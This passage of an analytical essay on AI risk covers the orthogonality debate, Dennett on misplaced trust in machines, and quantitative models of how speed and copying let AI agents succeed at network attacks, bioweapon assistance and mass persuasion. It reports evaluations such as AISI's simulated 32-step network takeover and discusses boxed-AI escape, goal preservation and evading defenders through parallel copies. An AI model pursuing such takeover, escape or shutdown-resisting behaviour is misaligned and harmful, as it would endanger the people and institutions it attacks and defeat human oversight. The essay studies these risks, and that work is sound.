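Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. People can reflect on their goals and give some up, so a superintelligence in this sense should be able to do so too. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a goal that something else has fixed. Because the argument switches between these two meanings, it doesn't prove its conclusion.

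They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence alone is enough for the argument. They consider a future program that is extraordinarily good at the board game Go. In the frightening stories, such a program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it killed all its opponents. To realise either of these things, it has to think about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to assume that it could do this but couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

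#### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could have both kinds of thought. He expects that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would, but would rarely change it.

Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to evaluate whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

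In exceptional cases, a machine built to make paperclips would change its goal because doing so produces more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the paperclip machine, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the paperclip machine takes up ecosystem protection. If the paperclip machine obeys, the more powerful one promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain.

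He gives a similar answer about the Go program, which he says could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program would reject the thought as false, much as an intelligent person rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "reduces the pleasure in the world", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because its goal has nothing to do with pleasure.

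Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover and that would move anyone who knew them to act. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements necessarily come with motivation or a reason to act. Dung adds that people who hold the first view are probably less likely to hold the second, so fewer hold both than those figures suggest.

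Dung also argues that the combination would give less protection than it seems to. The claim that moral judgements always motivate is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed, a philosopher who holds this view would say that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but that would not protect the victims. Even a machine that followed the true morality might not spare people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a morality that values only pleasure, under which a machine might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

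Häggström's reply works best for a machine with a single fixed goal that governs all its choices. People, by contrast, weigh many goals against one another and sometimes abandon the ones they were brought up with. Dung answers that people don't revise basic drives such as eating and breathing, though hunger strikers come close. He argues more convincingly that developers can train a system to pursue almost any score they choose, so its goals come from a different source than its skill. He leaves open whether this still holds when training produces skill across a wide range of real tasks.

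It is also unclear whether today's language-model agents have a fixed final goal. Their aims depend on their training, their instructions and, as the Hugging Face attack showed, messages from other agents. Researchers need experiments to find out how such a system would behave after reflecting on its goals, because neither side can settle this by analysing the word "intelligence".

Häggström's reply therefore defends only the possibility of a threat. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers often move from the claim that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals to the claim that it probably will, without justifying the step. The first claim is enough to refute anyone who says intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but the second needs evidence about how developers train their systems.

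Müller and Cannon's argument concerns extinction and doesn't apply to most other harm. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines will never have the abilities they would need in the frightening stories about AI. A computer can only calculate, so it can deal with something only through a mathematical model of it. They hold that nobody can adequately model complex systems such as brains, conversations and societies, because the parts of these systems change how they affect one another and behave differently in different settings. Records of what a society did last year are therefore a poor sample of what it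 will do next year, however many a program learns from. Since the human brain is such a system, they conclude that no computer will match it.

One property of many complex systems, chaos, shows why more computing power may not help much. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow by a constant factor, so

extra forecasting time = time for errors to double × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

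If errors double every two days, making measurements 1,000 times as accurate extends a forecast by about 20 days, and making them a million times as accurate extends it by about 40.

This is a serious objection to stories in which a machine predicts years in advance how governments and crowds will respond to each of its moves. But ruling has never required an adequate model of society. Dictators have seized countries while badly misjudging their own people, and corrected their plans as events unfolded. A machine could also watch what happens and adjust. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people cope with complex surroundings through evolved abilities that are not calculations a computer could copy.

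Developments since then count against the strong form of that answer. Their book, published a few months before ChatGPT was released, argues that machines will not master human language. They could fairly say that a chatbot's fluency is not mastery. Even so, language models became useful in conversation without anyone writing an adequate mathematical theory of it, which suggests that a rough model can accomplish a lot.

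Their argument is weakest when applied to smaller harms. To cut off a town's water, an attacker has to know which valves feed which streets. The pipe network is complicated, but it changes slowly, and engineers already have models of it.

### Dennett on misplaced trust

Searle and the others treat a machine's lack of understanding as a reason to worry less, but Dennett thinks it is the main thing to worry about. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he writes that the real danger is that people will overestimate how much their tools comprehend, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence", not that machines more intelligent than people will take over.

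In this account, a machine can do harm without a plan, a wish for power or great intelligence. The harm comes when a person or an institution gives it a job that requires understanding and it meets a case it doesn't understand. For instance, a water company might let an agent control its valves because the agent has done well for a year of ordinary weather. When the first hard frost comes, the agent misjudges it, and by then nobody on the night shift remembers how to run the network by hand.

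Britain's Post Office scandal shows that software nobody would call intelligent can do serious harm. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't. Horizon could not tell a theft from a software error. But for most of the following years, courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which the people who ran the branches could rarely do, so Horizon's figures carried more weight than the word of the accused. Prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people, some of whom went to prison.

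In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agrees with Searle that computers cannot think or know anything. He says they can still replace people in more and more tasks, because people have rebuilt their surroundings to suit computers. A program cannot turn a valve that only opens with a wrench, but once someone fits the valve with a motor and connects it to the network, the program can turn it without knowing what water is. Searle's published reply disputes Floridi's theory of information but does not address this point.

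People also tend to see minds in machines, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with his program that imitated a psychiatrist. Searle's argument did not reassure Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication. In a response in The Hedgehog Review (2014), he argued that people already behave as though computers believe and desire things, and that this is a greater danger than any future superintelligence. Language models make this mistake easier, because they can explain a concept well and still misapply it, as the potemkin tests showed.

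Better systems don't necessarily solve the problem, because people check a reliable system less. Suppose the company's agent makes a dangerous mistake in one decision out of 1,000, and staff who review every decision catch 95% of the mistakes. One decision in 20,000 then does harm. Later, the company installs a new agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 decisions, and the company stops the reviews to save money. Harmful decisions are now twice as common, even though the new agent makes dangerous mistakes a tenth as often.

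Dennett's remedies are aimed at the people who build and run AI systems. He wants developers to stop giving machines needlessly human touches, and he would treat hiding the gaps in a system's competence as fraud. In a 2019 essay he also proposes licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to press developers to look for weaknesses and disclose them. These measures would do little to stop a criminal who operates without a licence, but they suit the water company, whose managers mean no harm and only need to know what their agent can't do.

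## Where speed and numbers can replace understanding

A system with little understanding can still succeed at a task if it gets enough attempts. A burglar who tries every door in a street doesn't need to know how to pick a lock, as long as one household has forgotten to turn the key. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

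where n is the number of attempts. The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them fail.

Working understanding raises p. Speed and copying both raise n, because

n = copies × attempts per hour by each copy × hours available

Fifty copies that each take two hours over an attempt can make 100 attempts in four hours.

### A task with 32 steps

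Most serious attacks take many steps, so p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is very sensitive to skill. If a task has 32 independent steps and one mistake ruins the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all 32 in 0.9^32, or 3.4%, of its attempts.

| Success at each step | One attempt | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 43 million | 3 billion |
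| 70% | 1 in 91,000 | 0.1% | 63,000 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 8% | 875 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 97% | 20 |
| 95% | 19% | nearly 100% | 4 |

An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right is unlikely to succeed in a single attempt, but almost certain to succeed at least once in 100. If the chance is 50% a step, even a million attempts would produce a success only about 0.02% of the time. More attempts therefore help only above a threshold of skill, and that threshold falls slowly as attempts are added. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts needs an agent that gets about 80% of steps right to have an even chance of success. With a million attempts, the agent still needs to get about 64% right.

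The threshold is this high only because the agent has to start again after every mistake. If an agent with a 50% success rate per step can see immediately whether a step has worked, and can repeat it without penalty, it needs two tries per step on average. It finishes the task in about 64 tries at single steps, instead of billions of attempts at the whole task. The Slammer worm could spread by guessing addresses at random because a wrong guess barely slowed it down.

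*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a related result for one class of hard multi-step tasks. An agent that gets no signal about whether a step was right has to draw more samples at each step as the task gets longer. A check after each step removes the need for those extra samples. Neither checks nor more samples help with a step that the agent never gets right.

### Large language monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much more models could do with repeated attempts. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to repair faults in real software, it fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

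The same experiments showed that the formula can greatly overestimate how many problems a model will solve. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems when it had one attempt at each. The formula predicts that it would solve 86% with 10,000 attempts at each, but it solved 7.1%. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen less code in training.

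The gap for Gemma-2B arises because 0.02% is an average over easy and hard problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula works well for each individual problem, but a few problems that the model almost never solves lower the overall success rate. Suppose a model's average chance of success per attempt is 50%. If every problem had a 50% chance, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% of the problems unsolved. If the chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems, nine attempts would leave 10% unsolved.

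Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another model from 2024, which solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts should have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems, which limits how much adding a second model would help. Such correlated failures limit what an attacker can gain from extra copies. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share conditions such as the prompt or the difficulty, the chance of at least one success is never higher than the formula gives, and is usually lower.

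Among newer models, repeated attempts have sometimes made up for weaker ability, but not always. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher picked ten very hard mathematics problems that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run. GPT-5 tried each of them 100 more times and solved none. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the hardest group of problems, the same share as the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a problem that no model had solved before, so later models may still solve the problems that GPT-5 could not solve in 100 more attempts.

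### Successes that nobody recognises

Extra attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem, it got at least one right answer on 98% of them. But when Brown and colleagues used methods such as taking the most common answer to choose among the attempts, they got the right answer on only 41% of the problems, hardly more than with 100 attempts.

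Iyengar gives a formula for the limit. If a checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then however many attempts an agent makes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p))

For example, an agent might write plans for shutting down a water company's pumps, of which 1% would work. Even if a checker accepted 90% of the good plans and only 5% of the bad ones, just 15% of the plans it accepted would work, because bad plans so outnumber good ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed to this weakness in the tests that programmers use to check code. Asking several AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

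Some tasks have an almost perfect checker. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so it doesn't matter how many failed proofs came before the correct one. Epoch AI (2026) tracks 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and publishes formal proofs for them where it can. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems.

Sheer numbers are more dangerous in hacking than in schemes that depend on how a whole society will react. An attempt to break into a computer can be checked, like a proof of a theorem, because a stolen password either works or it doesn't. Nobody can tell whether a plan to bring down a government will work until somebody has carried it out, and a failure may rule out a second try.

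### A simulated attack on a company network

Britain's AISI has tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

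If the steps were independent, succeeding in three out of ten attempts would mean a success rate of 96.3% at each step, and six out of ten would mean 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the chance of a takeover. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the jump between versions could be partly luck.

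The steps were probably not independent either. Across all ten attempts in April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. If the steps were independent, those seven should have stopped after about 12. Perhaps the later steps were harder, or some attempts reached their computing limit before they went wrong. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and found that the model was still making progress up to that limit. An attacker with more computing power can therefore run longer attempts as well as more of them, and longer attempts raise p without any change in the weights.

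At a 30% success rate, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one takeover. But the simulated network had nobody defending it, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had also given the model its first foothold inside. On a real network, each failed attempt may teach the defenders something. If every failure carries a chance d that they notice and lock the attacker out for good, then

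chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

Suppose d is 10%. An agent with a 3.4% chance per attempt would succeed only 26% of the time, even if it never gave up. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt would succeed 81% of the time. An attacker gains more from skill and less from persistence when defenders learn.

An attacker can get around this with speed and copying. If the defenders need a day to act on an alarm, 100 copies that start at once can finish before anyone locks them out, and the original formula applies again. However, 100 simultaneous break-in attempts are much easier to notice than one.

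### Fast dogs and many chimpanzees

These sums treat understanding as a matter of degree. Some writers think that certain abilities are either present or absent, in which case p is zero for a mind that lacks the ability, and n doesn't matter. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubts that a dog whose mind was sped up enough to get through a thousand years of experience would gain a single human insight.

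Vinge thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. He imagines a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 19,000 years to think for each week of the masters' time, and would surely find some piece of "helpful advice" that led to freedom. On his view, speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks, but a human-level mind might need little more than speed to escape.

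People often use chimpanzees to make the same point about numbers. They argue that a million chimpanzees would not do the work of one scientist, so the quality of minds must matter more than their number.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human power comes mainly from large groups whose members learn from one another, and much less from individual brainpower. He describes tests in which children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and were far better only at learning from others.

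He also describes an isolated group of Inuit in north-west Greenland who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors were as intelligent as before, but none of them knew how to make kayaks or bows. They lived without these tools for about 40 years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them.

Henrich illustrates the argument with two imaginary peoples, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius has a 10% chance of working out a certain invention alone in a lifetime, and a Butterfly has a 0.1% chance. But each Genius has only one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. A person has a 50% chance of learning the invention from each friend who knows it. In the long run, about 18% of Geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9% of Butterflies. Once nearly everybody knows the invention, a Butterfly has ten chances to learn it and, by the repeated-attempts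 formula, fails at all ten only about once in 1,000.

The same model can also explain the chimpanzees. If the chance of learning from a friend were 5% instead of 50%, each Butterfly who knew the invention would pass it on to an average of 0.5 others. The knowledge would keep dying out, and only about 0.2% of Butterflies would have it at any time. A large group can outdo more brilliant individuals, but only if its members are good enough at learning from one another. Chimpanzees fall below that threshold, and adding more of them doesn't change this.

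Copies of a language model are well above the threshold for passing knowledge on. One copy can send another its notes word for word, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on their message board. Copies also start with much of what people have written down, which Henrich's Butterflies had to discover. They are worse at contributing different ideas because they share the same weights. Henrich's groups also improved their techniques by testing them in the world over many generations. Faster thinking shortens only part of that process, as Amdahl's law implies.

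Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put more weight on the quality of thinking in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. They count speed and copying among a machine's advantages, but they expect a superintelligence to win mainly by doing things that people don't know are possible. They compare this to an Aztec warrior who watched the first Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed that the strangers carried guns.

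The comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is good evidence that people can lose to methods they don't understand, but weaker evidence that winning this way takes a better kind of mind. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, and their guns came from centuries of small improvements by many people. Local allies and smallpox also helped them. Henrich could use the same story to support his own argument. The story should still worry anyone who hopes that a lack of genius will keep AI harmless, since a large, fast population of ordinary minds might develop unfamiliar techniques much sooner than Europe did, at least where experiments are quick.

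### Novices in a biology laboratory

Experiments in laboratory biology are slow, and people have to do them by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps beginners with this work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave each up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used harmless materials.

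Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, too few to tell us much about which group was better. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. By pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they didn't complete it.

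AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The models did worse when they had to analyse genetic sequences. They often recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Participants could repeat the tasks as often as they liked, but they didn't have time for many attempts or a dependable way to find out what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both the AI users and the others named YouTube as their most useful source.

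A thousand extra copies of the models would have made little difference in that laboratory, because each participant still had only one pair of hands, though better advice might have helped more. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't rule out a larger effect from later ones. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and joining the steps together.

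Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. A person who copies a known weapon relies on understanding that somebody else has already supplied. The main obstacles are practical skill, materials and secrecy, and a patient adviser might help a novice with some of the skill. Designing a novel weapon requires predicting how something that has never existed would behave. No existing account can show whether the prediction is right, and each test takes time and a well-equipped laboratory. Fast thinking and many copies can produce any number of ideas, but without working understanding nobody can tell which are worth testing. A model could therefore seriously increase the risk from known weapons while adding little to the risk from novel ones.

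### Persuasion by volume

Persuasion demands less of an attacker, because no particular conversation has to succeed and each extra one may win over another person. Copies of an AI can hold as many conversations as there are people willing to talk. It is less clear whether the persuader needs a good model of the listener or only needs to make many arguments.

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that AI persuaded people mainly by packing its replies with facts, and that tailoring the message to the person had only a small effect. The paper also mentions a 2024 study with a conflicting result, in which messages that AI had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

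*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In most, the persuader tried to change someone's view of a British policy, which that person rated from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them see what the AI would have said in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

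The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

#### How much of the effect was volume

Speed and length explain the AI's lead over the best people but not its whole effect. At full speed, it moved opinions by about 14 points compared with a chat about something else. At human speed and length, it still moved them by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary members of the public did. The remaining effect must have come from something else, such as knowing the subject and choosing good arguments.

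The number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups compared. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI made about 12 per conversation and the coached debaters only about five, yet the two were equally persuasive. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims directly, and a persuader who makes many claims may have other strengths.

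The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, which suggests that a detailed model of the listener adds little in a short exchange between strangers, at least when people do the modelling. An AI would still need enough understanding to follow what the other person writes and give a relevant answer. None of the experiments measured how well the AI understood the people it was talking to.

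Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI and professional fundraisers compete to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with what people gave after an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did. Scammers also ask strangers for money, but a study with a £1 bonus doesn't show how people would act with their savings at stake.

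Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A campaign that wanted a lasting change might have to repeat the conversations, though nobody has yet tested whether that works. One person would need about 12 years of full-time work to hold 100,000 conversations at the median length of 14 minutes, while enough copies of an AI could hold them all in an afternoon. The campaign would still have to find 100,000 people willing to talk for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay their participants.
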